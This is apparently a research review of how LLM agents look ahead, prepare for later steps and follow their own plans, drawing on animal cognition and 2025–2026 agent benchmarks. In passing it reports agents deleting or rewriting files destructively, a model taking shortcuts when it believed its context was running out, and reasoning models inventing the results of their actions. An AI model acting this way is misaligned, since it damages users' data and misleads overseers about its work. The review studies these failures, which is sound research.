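The human player also reached dead ends in 52 of 69 attempts at Bolt Unscrew levels. The player eventually cleared all 16 levels, so 53 attempts failed, all but one of them after reaching a dead end. In Nut and Bolt, the player typically made five moves, starting with the one that made the level unwinnable, before undoing a move or restarting.

The player solved Bolt Unscrew Hard largely by trial and error, with 52 restarts and 2,500 clicks in under an hour. Agents couldn't fail nearly as often in the same time. Without code, a general-purpose agent typically made about 100 calls to its screen-control tool per objective, with an average of about two clicks or other inputs per call.

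The human and GPT-6 Astra differed most clearly on the fourth Hard level, which has 14 boards and starts with four free holes. Both began by filling all four holes without removing a board, and neither foresaw that this was a dead end. The human changed the opening on the second attempt and removed 12 boards, then cleared the level on the third. With code allowed, Astra reached the same dead end in each of its first five attempts and cleared the level on the eighth. Without code, it reached this level with only two minutes left.

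In Nut and Bolt, the ranking was reversed. The player moves colored nuts between bolts until each stack has a single color, and can lose by using up the empty space. On Nightmare, the hardest level, Astra needed 65 changes to the stacks and no restarts, while the human needed 431 changes and 17 restarts. An agent that considered only the present move seems unlikely to do this on a long level with dead ends, although a good learned rule about keeping space free might be enough.

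Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to what is visible on the screen. Finished stacks in Nut and Bolt show the player's progress, whereas a free hole in Bolt Unscrew doesn't look like progress. This explanation is plausible, but it was offered after the fact for two results, and wasting free space also hurts players in Nut and Bolt.

One player completed every objective in the time allowed, which shows that a person can do it but is weak evidence of how well people usually do. A less patient player might have given up on Bolt Unscrew Hard. Each agent also had only one run per objective in each setting.

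The experiments with hints, memory and rules used only GPT-5.6 models at medium reasoning effort. Their software differed from the main test's and kept only the latest 12 turns and four images, plus summaries. Astra did much better than these models overall, so we can't assume that the strongest agents fail in the same way. But Astra reached the same dead end five times on the fourth level, which suggests that it shared the weakness in at least one game.

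### Bookings, budgets and wrong diagnoses

In practical tasks, agents often create the obstacles that later stop them. *OutfitterBench* (Huang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) has agents run a simulated camping-equipment rental shop for 200 days. They buy equipment, set prices and handle about 1,100 booking requests. The system lets them confirm a booking without checking whether the equipment will be available.

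Suppose the shop has one tent, which a customer has booked for Saturday, and cleaning a returned tent takes until at least the next day. The agent can rent the tent to someone else until Thursday and still have time to clean it. But if the second customer keeps it until Saturday, it won't be ready before Sunday. That extra rental looks profitable when the agent accepts it, but it leaves the shop without a clean tent for the Saturday booking.

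Several of the seven models earned less than a simple rule-based program, and only the best model beat the program in both simulated worlds. Some agents repeatedly scheduled equipment without leaving time for cleaning, though they had information about the delay. Others were too cautious and kept equipment idle for a booking when they could have fitted in a short rental first.

These conflicts are easier to undo than a box pushed into a corner, since the agent can cancel a booking and pay compensation. They may also result from poor memory as much as poor foresight. Each day began with a new model session, so the agent had to rely on business records and its own notes to know what it had promised.

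Using part of a fixed budget is a simpler kind of irreversible action. *R³-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gave models six problems to solve with one shared budget and compared the results with what each model could solve when it worked on one problem at a time. In one setting, agents could take only a fifth of the actions they would normally use, and a counter showed how many remained. GPT-5.5 missed some problems that it could have solved with a better division of the budget, and it missed 66% of these mainly because it had used the actions on other problems. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figure was 59%.

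When models worked without tools, they were always less accurate on the sixth problem than on the first, even though the order was random. This looks like greedy choice, where the model works on whatever problem comes first and has too little left for later ones. But a model can't be sure in advance how hard each problem will be, while the researchers used earlier runs to work out the better division.

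Another experiment required agents to take one action on every problem before taking a second on any. Under this rule, DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved an average of 4.10 of the six programming problems, up from 2.60, but GLM-5.2's average in mathematics fell from 4.48 to 4.04. A brief look at a programming problem gives the agent useful information because it can run tests, but in mathematics it may just use up an action.

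A coding agent can also reach a dead end without changing any files. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, studied 47 failed runs of an agent using Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small model. They restored the exact state at many points in each run, let the agent continue repeatedly from each one, and measured how often it succeeded. If the agent almost never succeeded from some point onward, they called that point the point of no return.

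In one run, the agent searched for a file at step 6 and settled on the wrong class, a part of the program unrelated to the bug. Its success rate fell from 9 in 32 to 0 in 32. The search left the files intact, so the task was as solvable as before, but the agent didn't abandon its wrong diagnosis.

In 35 of the 47 runs, the biggest drop in the agent's chance of success came no later than its first edit. A single step accounted for at least half of the total loss in 17 runs, while the decline was more gradual in the other 30. The researchers also restarted the task from scratch in 30 runs where their measurements favored it. Fresh attempts succeeded 39% of the time, compared with 26% for continuing, even though they had only the remaining budget. This agent's problem was a failure to reconsider, which is different from a lack of foresight. In Bratman's terms, it was too committed to an early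 decision.

### Not foreseeing, not seeing and not knowing

An experimenter could find out why an agent pushes the Sokoban box into the corner by first asking it where the box and the walls are, whether the worker can pull a box, where the box will be after a push to the left, and which pushes will then be possible. A wrong answer about the walls suggests that the agent misperceives the board, and a wrong answer about pulling suggests that it doesn't know the rules. If the agent answers everything correctly but still pushes left when playing, it can work out the consequences but doesn't use them when it chooses a move.

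Misreading the board can account for a large share of failures in Sokoban, at least in small models. In *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained models on boards written as strings of symbols, much like the room above. After ordinary reinforcement learning, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 25.6% of the puzzles. When the input also gave the coordinates of the player, boxes and goals, the trained model solved 52.7%. Training it to predict the next state before reinforcement learning raised this to 59.8%, so most of the improvement came from the clearer description of the board.

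By contrast, giving a model with 3 billion parameters the coordinates of everything in the puzzle lowered its score from 31.4% to 26.2%. When the model was also trained to predict the results of its moves, its score rose to 49.7%.

Poor record-keeping can also look like poor planning. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous Strategy Learning in Large Language Model Reasoning*, trained models to write out a systematic search through resource-conversion puzzles that contain dead ends. They located the first mistake in each of 5,318 faulty responses. About 92% of these mistakes came at steps where the model had to record whether a situation was new or already reached. Only 63 came from choosing the wrong situation to explore next. The result shows that a model can follow a sound search method and still fail because it loses track of which situations it has reached. The training supplied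 that method, so the result doesn't show that models search well unprompted.

Agents that work with files often fail simply because they act before reading the files that would show them the consequences. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) describes coding agents that had to delete an irrelevant file and removed the wrong one because they hadn't checked which other files used it. In file-management tasks, agents skipped or misread such dependencies in up to 67.5% of cases.

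*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) tested a file system that makes some of these mistakes reversible by listing every change after a command and letting the agent return to an earlier snapshot. In one test, Claude ran a formatting script that also rewrote two source files and deleted two documentation files. After receiving the list of changes, Claude inspected the damage and restored the snapshot. It then read the script, which it could have done before running it, and concluded that the script was destructive. In another case, Claude accepted unwanted changes to two settings files because they looked like part of the job.

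## Actions taken in preparation for a later step

Reading that formatting script before running it would have been a preparatory action. Unlike dead ends, which mostly show that an agent failed to look ahead, preparation can be evidence that it did, because an agent that considers only the present has no reason to prepare. But such an agent may still prepare out of habit. Psychologists have spent decades trying to rule out that explanation in animals, and much of their method also applies to language-model agents.

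### Tools for later and food for tomorrow

In *Apes save tools for future use* (2006), Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call tested whether bonobos and orangutans would keep a tool they couldn't use yet. According to Bräuer and Call's *Apes Produce Tools for Future Use* (2015), an ape spent five minutes in a room with a locked food dispenser and four tools, one of which would later release the food. The experimenters then sent the ape to a waiting room and removed any tools it had left behind. An hour later it returned to find the dispenser unlocked, but it could get the food only if it had taken the right tool with it and brought it back. The apes did this more often than expected by chance, and a second experiment extended the result to a delay of 14 hours.

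To test whether the apes simply liked carrying the tool, the researchers repeatedly showed the apes the grapes and then took the grapes away, leaving no reason to bring the tool. According to Science News' *Mental Leap*, two of the four apes in this test never brought it and the other two seldom did.

Other psychologists objected that an ape might keep a tool because it recognizes a useful object, without thinking ahead. Bräuer and Call therefore gave 25 apes only raw material, two soft wooden boards that they could split into sticks. Each stick could push one grape out of a tube and was then lost. The apes had eight minutes to prepare before they could reach the tubes, and then 50 or 120 seconds to use their sticks. They needed eight sticks in some trials, one in others, and none when the grapes were lying on a table.

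They made sticks in advance most often when they needed eight, which supports the view that they were preparing for the task ahead. But they made fewer than two per trial on average, so they hardly matched the number to the need. (With 50 seconds of access, the paper has them preparing more often for the table than for a single grape. This is at odds with its own discussion and may be a slip.)

Nicola Clayton and her colleagues at Cambridge ran the best-known experiments on birds. Mongabay's *Birds plan for the future* (2007) reports that eight western scrub-jays spent alternate mornings in two compartments, one with breakfast and one without. When the jays could store food in the evening, they put most of it in the compartment without breakfast. A bird that had learned to associate that compartment with hunger might do the same without thinking about the morning. In a second experiment,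 the jays got breakfast in both compartments, but always one food in the first and another in the second. They tended to store in each compartment the food it would lack, so an association with hunger can't fully explain their behavior, though a general tendency to spread foods around still might.

### What counts as preparation

These experiments suggest four criteria. Two are part of the definition of a preparatory action, which must have no present benefit and serve a later need. In Susan Milius's example, a cat waiting by a mouse hole is already hunting rather than preparing to hunt. Animal researchers often require the future need to differ from the animal's current one, which excludes a hungry animal looking for food. Agents don't get hungry, so the nearest equivalent is to require that the action serve a later step rather than the current one.

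The situation should also be novel. In one experiment that Bräuer and Call describe, squirrel monkeys learned to take the smaller of two portions of food, because the food made them thirsty and their water came back sooner if they took less. Critics replied that the monkeys could have learned this by trial and error over many rounds. This objection is much harder to avoid with language models, which have had far more training. A coding agent that writes a test before a fix is following common programming advice, and an agent that gathers wood before crafting a pickaxe is doing what many game guides recommend.

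Finally, the action should depend on whether it will be needed later. The apes met this criterion when they stopped bringing the tool if there were no grapes. It is the most useful of the four criteria for language-model agents because an experimenter can easily remove the reason for preparing, while nobody can check everything a model read in training.

### Agents that look around first

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026), in *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, recorded how five models spread their actions over a game. The agent has to collect three keys on a grid and leave through a door. It sees only the five-by-five area around it, but it can use energy to scan, which widens its view for one step, or to measure, which reveals the contents of nearby hidden squares. It can also interact with the square in front of it, which may produce a key or a hazard. The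 map changes during play, and some moves fail at random.

GPT-5.2, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash did most of their scanning and measuring in the first few steps and then mainly moved. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka call this a "sense-then-act" pattern and interpret it as reducing uncertainty before navigating. *Pushing Forward Pareto Frontiers of Proactive Agents with Behavioral Agentic Optimization* (2026) similarly describes agents as doing "prospective planning" when they gather information early and then turn towards submitting an answer.

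Qwen3, running without a reasoning mode, by contrast rarely scanned or measured. It spent much of its energy interacting with squares early on, which Pezeshkpour and Hruschka interpret as myopic trial and error. It won one of 150 games. Myopia could explain this record, but so could a poor grasp of the controls, since interacting with most squares does nothing.

Scanning and measuring use energy and don't bring the agent any closer to the door, so they meet the first two criteria, but the evidence is weaker on the other two. "Look around, then move" is good advice in almost any game, and a model could apply it without considering what it will need to know. The prompt also included explanations of both actions and an instruction to be robust under uncertainty. The only history it included was recent events and past actions, with a three-by-three view in the log. A scan could therefore guide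 the next move, but most of what it revealed was probably gone a step or two later, too soon to be much use for a distant one.

GPT-5 mini gathered the most information early on. In a separate test, its average number of measurements rose from 0 to 2.6 as the share of hidden squares increased, so it measured more when it needed more information. But a rule such as "measure when you see a hidden square" would produce the same rise. It is also unclear whether the extra preparation helped. GPT-5 mini used the fewest steps in the games it won, but it won fewer games than the other three models on the two smaller grids.

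Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, formed a less favourable impression from fog-covered grids, where squares became visible as the agent approached. GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-5.1-Thinking both backtracked needlessly and headed for dead ends they had already seen. The researchers describe "tunnel vision", in which the model reasoned about its current position and ignored its earlier moves. They soon abandoned this version of the task and don't report how often these errors occurred, so the evidence is informal.

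### Measuring less when measuring is only a step

Preparation may also suffer because an agent doesn't try very hard. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the extent to which a model uses the abilities it has to achieve the goal it was given. Let *R* be the model's average result, *R*₀ the average result of acting at random, and *R*\* the result it would get by fully using its abilities. Then

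goal-directedness = (*R* − *R*₀) / (*R*\* − *R*₀)

One task is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Each block is between 5 and 10 cm high, so two random blocks make a 15 cm tower on average. If a model measures well enough to reach 17 cm but builds towers of 16 cm, its goal-directedness is (16 − 15) / (17 − 15), or 0.5. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it builds towers as tall as its measuring ability allows.

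The agent has to measure the blocks, and each measurement has a typical error of 10%. Averaging four measurements halves that error. To find out how well each model could measure, the researchers gave it a separate task in which it only had to estimate the height of one block. Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, noted that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead anyway. Three of its five readings were above 10 cm, taller than any block could be.

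The longer context didn't explain the drop. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash also stacked blocks as well in a larger task as in isolation, even though stacking comes last. The models seem to have reduced their effort mainly in the preparatory step, where skimping has no visible effect until later. Most of these models date from 2024, though, and the researchers excluded reasoning models because those models often made up the results of their actions. The score also doesn't measure lookahead, since a model that always measured everything ten times would do well on it.

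*What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (2026) attributes a similar shortage of exploration to training. It argues that agents learn to finish tasks in as few interactions as possible, which discourages them from finding out more than the task seems to require. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) works around this by having the agent explore before it sees the task, then adding a summary of what it learned to the prompt. The agent is then well prepared, but it did not decide to prepare, since the scaffold required the exploration.

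Agents gather a lot of information even when they have no use for it. *Read and Ignore* (2026) studied agents in simulated public services. With no particular task, the agents read the main records in 96.9% of runs and spent 27.3% of all their turns rereading files. When they had to write a summary of the records, they read them in only 50.0% of runs. If the agents were reading to prepare for later steps, they should have read the records more often when they needed them.

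### Two versions of one task

A better test compares two tasks that differ only in whether they include the step the agent might prepare for. Suppose an agent has to update a shop's website, and its instructions say that the old server, which holds an access log among other files, will shut down when the update is done. In one version, the final request is for the day with the most visitors, which the agent can work out only from the log. In the other, it is for the longest product description, which is on the new server. The preparatory action is copying the log before the shutdown.

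An experimenter would run each version 50 times and compare how often the agent copies the log. These invented results show what three kinds of agent might do:

| Agent | Copies the log when needed | Copies the log when not needed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks ahead to the final request | 46 of 50 | 3 of 50 | 86 points |
| Saves files before any shutdown | 47 of 50 | 46 of 50 | 2 points |
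| Considers only the current step | 2 of 50 | 1 of 50 | 2 points |

The agent with the habit prepares almost every time it needs to, so it would look like a planner to someone who read only the left-hand column. With 50 runs of each version, a difference of up to about 20 points could be due to chance.

Unneeded copying must carry a penalty, or it may simply be a sensible precaution. Bräuer and Call make this point about their apes, for which a spare stick was useful if the first got stuck. A tight limit on commands would help, because an agent that copied the log unnecessarily would run out before it finished. *NFTBench* (2026), a set of tasks involving digital collectibles, includes two checks of this kind. Its designers change one fact between paired tasks and confirm that the actions that solve one task fail on the other. They also run both solutions one after the other, in either order,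 and require this to fail on at least one task. An agent therefore can't pass both tasks by replaying one known solution or by running both.

In another version of the website task, the final request would need the log but the old server would stay on, so the agent would have no reason to copy anything. An agent following the rule "copy any file that a later request needs" would still copy the log, while one that works out what will still be available would not.

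### Keys without doors and records best left unread

Few studies of language-model agents make this comparison. Arghal and colleagues come closest, using a fully visible grid similar to the corridor with the locked door. GPT-OSS-20B picked up the key in all 100 runs when a locked door blocked the way. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model picked it up in 17% of runs.

The 83-point difference rules out a fixed habit of collecting keys as the main explanation. But the prompt told the agent to fetch the key first if a door blocked its path, so the agent only had to follow that instruction. A door that is visible but off the shortest route would be a better test. The agent also showed some sign of habit. When there was no door, 75% of its wrong moves took it towards the useless key. The researchers suggest this may come from the association between keys and progress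 in games.

*Seen Is Set in Stone* (Zhang, 2026) tests agents in a setting where looking ahead sometimes means not gathering information. The agent can read records about past events, then travel back in time and change something. Under one rule, reading has no side effects, while under the other, the agent can't change any fact it has read.

In one story, a dance goes ahead only if a golden dragon head was on the troupe's van and the troupe goes to the right gate. There is a 30% chance that someone loaded the head, and the agent can go back and load it. A notice names the gate, and a photo shows whether the head was left behind. Under the second rule, an agent that reads only the notice always succeeds. An agent that looks at the photo first has only a 30% chance of success, because there is a 70% chance that it sees the head still in the hall and can no longer move it.

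Zhang drafted the stories with Claude Opus 5.5 and then revised them. Thirty contain a trap like the photo, and each model played these 12 times under each rule. The prompts for the two rules differ by one paragraph. This is how often each model read the trap:

| Model | Reading is harmless | Reading locks the fact | Locked, with a note on each record |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 36% | 4% | 0% |
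| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 43% | 28% | 4% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 48% | 39% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 41% | 56% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 79% | 72% | 81% |

DeepSeek Flash's behavior is some of the best evidence that an agent can look ahead without being prompted to. The model avoided the traps but still read the records it needed, including some that were worth reading even though they locked a fact. A habit of reading less wouldn't produce this pattern, and routines for this unusual form of time travel are unlikely to be common in training data.

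Claude Sonnet 5.5 read the trap more often when doing so was harmful. It succeeded in 67% of runs, while the best strategy would have succeeded in 91%. Once a trap had locked a change it needed, it usually gave up on that change or wrote that trying it would fail, which shows it understood the rule. Haiku and Luna almost never tried a locked change. All three models could work out the consequence after reading a trap but often didn't do so before.

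The notes in the last column specify which fact each record locks. A vaguer note, which said only that reading the record could make some changes impossible, worked about as well. It reduced trap reading to 3% for Haiku, 6% for Luna and 1% for Sonnet, even though it also appeared on harmless records. These models evidently could look ahead but needed a reminder to do so. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) similarly found that many agents with access to a simulator for predicting future states rarely called it, even when it would have improved their predictions.

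### Groceries, backups and notes

Household robots often prepare for later tasks because their designers built them to. In *Anticipate, Adapt, Act* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B predicts the next four tasks a user is likely to assign. When the user asks for salmon, it predicts that serving coffee and washing the dishes will follow. A separate planning program then treats the current and predicted tasks as joint goals. *Generic-to-Specific Reasoning and Learning for Scalable Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) uses a similar design, in which a robot fetching eggs for breakfast can also pick up ingredients for lunch. The language model only predicts tasks in these systems, so they don't show that a model would prepare for later tasks without being asked to predict them.

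Making a backup is a clear case of preparation, because a backup is useful only if a later step goes wrong. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* collected public reports of agents damaging or leaking files. Of the cases with a known outcome, 40% were unrecoverable, including losses of personal files without backups and of work not yet saved to version control. These agents evidently hadn't made a usable copy first. The figure is weak evidence of how often agents make backups, though, because people report disasters and not the occasions when a backup made one harmless. A simple test would compare how often agents make backups in two otherwise identical versions of a task, one in which a risky command can be undone and one in which it can't.

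Agents on long tasks often write notes before older material drops out of their context. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) describes a computer-operating agent with a note-taking tool. The agent can record an overdue total from a spreadsheet, then switch to a document and use the number in a report. It doesn't need the note until the spreadsheet is out of view, so this looks like good preparation.

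However, training can produce the same behavior directly. *MEMENTO* (2026) trains an agent to answer questions about a book too long to read at once. Part of the agent's reward depends on writing at least one note before each context reset. It must also write fewer than five notes in total, with no two in a row and no two nearly the same. An agent trained this way could take notes at the right moments without any representation of the reset.

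Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) describes a rough matched comparison that came about by accident. The company's engineers report that the model wrote summaries and notes without being asked, more often as it neared the end of its context window. It also took shortcuts when it wrongly judged that it was running out of room. The engineers then enabled a million-token context window but capped its use at 200,000 tokens. With apparently plenty of room left, the model stopped rushing.

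Its behavior therefore depended on how much room it appeared to have, which is consistent with preparing for the end of its context. The engineers suspect that the model learned to do this in training, and they give no counts. The notes were poor preparation. They sometimes paraphrased the task and left out important details, and the agent did worse when it had to rely on them alone.

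## Whether agents carry out the plans they state

Many agents write a list of steps before they start work, and many scaffolds supply one. The list helps only if the agent later uses it. Researchers can compare the list with the trajectory to check whether the agent followed it, but the interpretation of a match or mismatch depends on whether the list came from the agent or the scaffold.

### Instructed plans, declared plans and unstated intentions

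An instructed plan comes from the user or the scaffold. Researchers can change it and keep everything else the same to test whether a plan affects behavior. But an agent that follows an instructed plan isn't showing its own foresight, and it might have taken the same steps without the plan.

A declared plan is one that the agent writes before acting. If the agent's actions match the plan, it described its later steps correctly, but the same habits could have produced both the plan and the actions. A mismatch is more informative because it shows that the written plan didn't control what the agent did, though the agent may still have been following another plan that it never wrote down.

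Researchers have to infer a model's unstated intentions, since there is no text to compare with its actions. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, interrupted gpt-oss-20b at many points while it reasoned about its next move in a grid world, and forced it to choose immediately. The forced choice typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. When the model announced a decision in its text, the forced choice had almost always settled already, typically 523 tokens earlier. A model can therefore settle on an action well before stating it. However, each decision was about a single move, so this doesn't show that the model intended a whole sequence.

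### Navigate, reproduce, patch, validate

In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) studied plans that agents are instructed to follow, using 21,120 trajectories of SWE-agent, a scaffold for agents that repair software. Most of the tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports and requests from GitHub. SWE-agent's standard instructions give the agent a four-phase plan: navigate the code to find the problem, reproduce the bug with a new test that fails, patch the code, and validate the patch with tests.

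The researchers ran four models in eight settings: no plan, the standard plan, the standard plan repeated every five steps, and five altered versions of the plan. The altered versions left out reproduction, left out validation, added runs of the project's existing tests, added a closing summary, or moved the patch ahead of reproduction. A program assigned each action to a phase. Two of the researchers labeled 320 actions by hand, and their labels agreed almost perfectly with the program's.

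Liu and colleagues then calculated three measures of how well each trajectory matched its plan:

- coverage = planned phases that appear ÷ phases in the plan
- order = the largest number of planned phases that first appear in the right order ÷ phases in the plan
- fidelity = phases in the plan ÷ (phases in the plan + other kinds of phase that appear)

Overall compliance is their geometric mean:

compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)

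In one trajectory, the agent wrote a test (reproduction) before it had looked through the code (navigation). All four phases appeared, so coverage was 1. At most three were in the right order, so order was 0.75. The agent did nothing outside the plan, so fidelity was 1. Compliance was (1 × 0.75 × 1)^(1/3), or about 0.91.

Another agent went straight from navigation to the patch and submitted it. Its coverage and order scores were both 0.5 because only two of the four phases appeared. Compliance was (0.5 × 0.5 × 1)^(1/3), or about 0.63, so skipping a phase is counted twice, since it lowers both coverage and order. An agent that went through all four phases backwards would also get 0.63, from 1 × 0.25 × 1, so the separate scores are more informative than compliance alone.

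The order measure uses only the first appearance of each phase, so an agent can return to patching after a failed test without lowering its score. Fidelity, however, drops when an agent runs the project's existing tests, which is good practice but isn't in the standard plan.

### What happened when the plan changed

Without the plan, the models followed routines learned in training. Devstral-small, a coding model from the French company Mistral, still mostly navigated, reproduced, patched and validated. GPT-5 mini did much the same but often left out reproduction. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 mostly navigated and patched. Devstral-small's close match to the standard plan is therefore weak evidence that it was following instructions.

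The setting that moved the patch ahead of reproduction is a better test because the instructed order conflicts with the agent's usual one. Devstral-small usually kept to the standard order. In the runs where it fixed the bug, its average order score was 0.75, exactly the score for completing all four phases in the standard order when the instructions swap two of them. DeepSeek-V3 often patched straight after navigating, as instructed, but it also tended to do that when given no plan.

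Instructions had some effect on these habits. When the plan left out only the reproduction step, Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini still wrote reproduction tests, but less consistently than with no plan.

All four models fixed fewer bugs without the standard plan. The drop was small for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini, whose own routines resembled the plan, and larger for the DeepSeek models, which had often skipped parts of the plan when given it. A plan can apparently help an agent that doesn't follow it closely, which fits Suchman's description of plans as resources.

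Liu and colleagues also conclude that an incomplete plan does more harm than no plan. GPT-5 mini did much worse when the plan omitted validation, probably because it relied on that phase to catch bad patches. DeepSeek-R1 wrote malformed tool calls on 349 of the 497 tasks when the plan omitted reproduction. But adding a harmless summary to the end of the plan caused the same problem on 413 tasks, so its failures may have had little to do with the plan's content.

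Repeating the plan every five steps raised the success rate of all four models, but compliance improved only for DeepSeek-V3 and stayed about the same for the others. Liu and colleagues say the reminders kept agents from wandering into places such as unrelated directories. Such wandering still counts as navigation, so the compliance score would not reflect it.

With Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1, successful runs followed the plan significantly more closely than failed ones, but this was not true of the other two models. GPT-5 mini followed the plan more closely on harder problems, which it was more likely to fail, so a simple correlation between compliance and success would make the plan look useless or even harmful.

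### Plans that agents write for themselves

*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) examined this question using three models and four benchmarks: household chores in ALFWorld, software repairs in SWE-bench Verified, and website tasks in Mind2Web and WebArena.

In the first condition, an agent used the ordinary *ReAct* loop with no declared plan. In the second, it chose a type of plan and wrote one, which the scaffold placed in the context of the same loop. In the third, the scaffold enforced the type of plan the agent chose. Depending on the type, the scaffold held the agent to a fixed list of steps, had it revise the remaining steps after each one, gave it subgoals one at a time, or ran several alternative plans and kept the best result.

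To check the second condition, the researchers removed any text that didn't describe an action, then matched each remaining step to an action in the trajectory. An agent passed only if every step had a match and the matches came in the declared order, though other actions could come between them.

In one example, the plan was to go to the countertop, take a mug, go to the sink, clean the mug, go to the coffee machine and put the mug in it. The agent tried one countertop, found the mug on another, and then did everything else in order. It passed the check because going to the second countertop only added an action. If it had taken the mug to the coffee machine without cleaning it, it would have failed, even if the mug had already been clean.

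Most agents failed, with pass rates ranging from 12.1% for Gemma-4-26B on software repairs to 67.9% for DeepSeek-V4 on WebArena. The abstract's range for the other three benchmarks, 22% to 45%, omits the lowest result. The table shows the lowest and highest results among the three models, by number of plan steps.

| Benchmark | All plans | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps | Over 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
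| ALFWorld | 21.5–27.4% | 36.5–49.6% | 4.8–21.4% | 0–1.2% | 0% |
| Mind2Web | 28.2–44.6% | 24.8–39.2% | 13.4–31.2% | 8.6–12.7% | 4.2–11.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 12.1–25.4% | 13.3–25.6% | 4.1–15.5% | 5.6–21.2% | 0–3.6% |
| WebArena | 42.2–67.9% | 59.1–68.7% | 39.7–64.1% | 18.4–52.3% | 5.4–32.5% |

Longer plans are bound to fail more often, because one missed step fails the whole plan and small risks at each step add up, as in LeCun's argument about errors. This roughly accounts for DeepSeek-V4's fall on ALFWorld, from 36.7% for plans of four or five steps to 21.4% for six or seven. It can't account for Gemma's fall from 49.6% to 4.8%, since a constant failure rate per step would have left at least 29%. The longer plans may have been for harder tasks, and agents had only 24 actions to finish, so the extra decline doesn't necessarily mean that Gemma forgot its plan.

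The percentages are rough because people often disagree about whether an agent has followed its plan. Two people judged 100 of the ALFWorld trajectories and agreed on only 71% of them. Their kappa score was 0.35, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The automatic check scored 0.31 and 0.34 against the two people, so it agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other.

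### When the scaffold enforces the plan

Putting a declared plan in the context made little difference to success, while some of the enforced plans helped a great deal. These are the results for DeepSeek-V4:

| How the agent worked | ALFWorld | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| No declared plan | 44.0% | 38.4% |
| Plan in the context only | 48.0% | 36.0% |
| Fixed list, enforced | 55.6% | 37.2% |
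| Remaining steps revised along the way | 63.3% | 39.5% |
| Subgoals handed out one by one | 84.0% | 44.2% |
| Several plans tried, best result kept | 91.8% | 40.0% |

The main reported gain, from 48% to 92% on ALFWorld, comes from comparing a single attempt with about three attempts, each starting from a fresh copy of the environment. To make the comparison fairer, Oota and colleagues also gave the ordinary loop three attempts and had the same judge pick the best. Trying several plans still scored 12 to 38 percentage points higher on ALFWorld, depending on the model.

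The fixed list, which comes closest to just making the agent follow its stated plan, helped this model least. Most of the gain came from methods that also let the agent revise its plan, split up the work or start again. The experiment shows that a scaffold can use a plan much better than the ordinary loop does, but not that agents failed mainly because they strayed from their plans.

### A poor plan or poor execution

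The quality of the written plans doesn't explain the failures either. A language-model judge rated DeepSeek-V4's ALFWorld plans 2.84 out of 3 on average in the condition where the agent succeeded 48% of the time. Within each condition, better-rated plans were hardly more likely to lead to success.

These ratings come from the goal-plan-action framework in *What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025). It scores plan quality and plan adherence separately, each from 0 to 3, because an agent can faithfully carry out a useless plan or ignore a good one. When assessing the first plan, the judge of plan quality may consider only the goal, the available tools and the plan itself, not what the agent did afterwards.

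Jia and colleagues applied the framework to research agents that answer difficult questions by searching the web. Other experts had already marked 281 errors in 59 test trajectories. Jia and colleagues sorted these by cause, assigning some errors more than one. They attributed 65 errors to poor adherence to the plan and only 14 to a poor plan. Of the 65, 52 were serious. In one case, the agent planned to search for a climate report but instead tried to open it at a file path it had not checked. In another, the agent gave its final answer without visiting the pages it had planned to read.

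A skipped step is easier to spot than a weakness in a plan, which may account for part of the difference. The automated judges caught 89% of the adherence errors but only 71% of the plan errors.

### Correct reasoning followed by a different action

An agent can also act against its own conclusion within a single step. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLMs are Greedy Agents* with Gemma 2 27B, a Google model from 2024. The agent had 50 turns to press buttons, each of which gave random rewards with a different, unknown average. It had to balance pressing the best button so far against trying others that might be better.

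The researchers told the model to use a standard algorithm for this problem. The algorithm scores each button by adding its average reward so far to a bonus that shrinks with every press of that button, then selects the button with the highest score. With a bonus of √(1/*n*) after *n* presses, a button that has averaged 1.13 over three presses scores 1.71, and one that has averaged 0.54 over four presses scores 1.04. An untried button has an infinite score, so the algorithm tries every button once before it repeats any.

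The model identified the right button in 87% of its written calculations. When its calculation was correct, it pressed that button only 21% of the time and made the greedy choice 58% of the time (64% according to the paper's introduction). The greedy choice is the highest-scoring button among those already tried. It differs from the right button only while some buttons remain untried, so in these cases the model worked out that it should try a new button but pressed one it had already tried.

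Gemma 2 is an old model that lacks the training reasoning models get. Schmied and colleagues found that reinforcement learning made smaller versions of it explore more. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) reports a similar effect in a test of whether models call a tool when they need one. The ordinary version of Qwen3-235B made the right judgment but took the wrong action more often than the reverse, by 43 percentage points. The difference was 2 points for the reasoning version.

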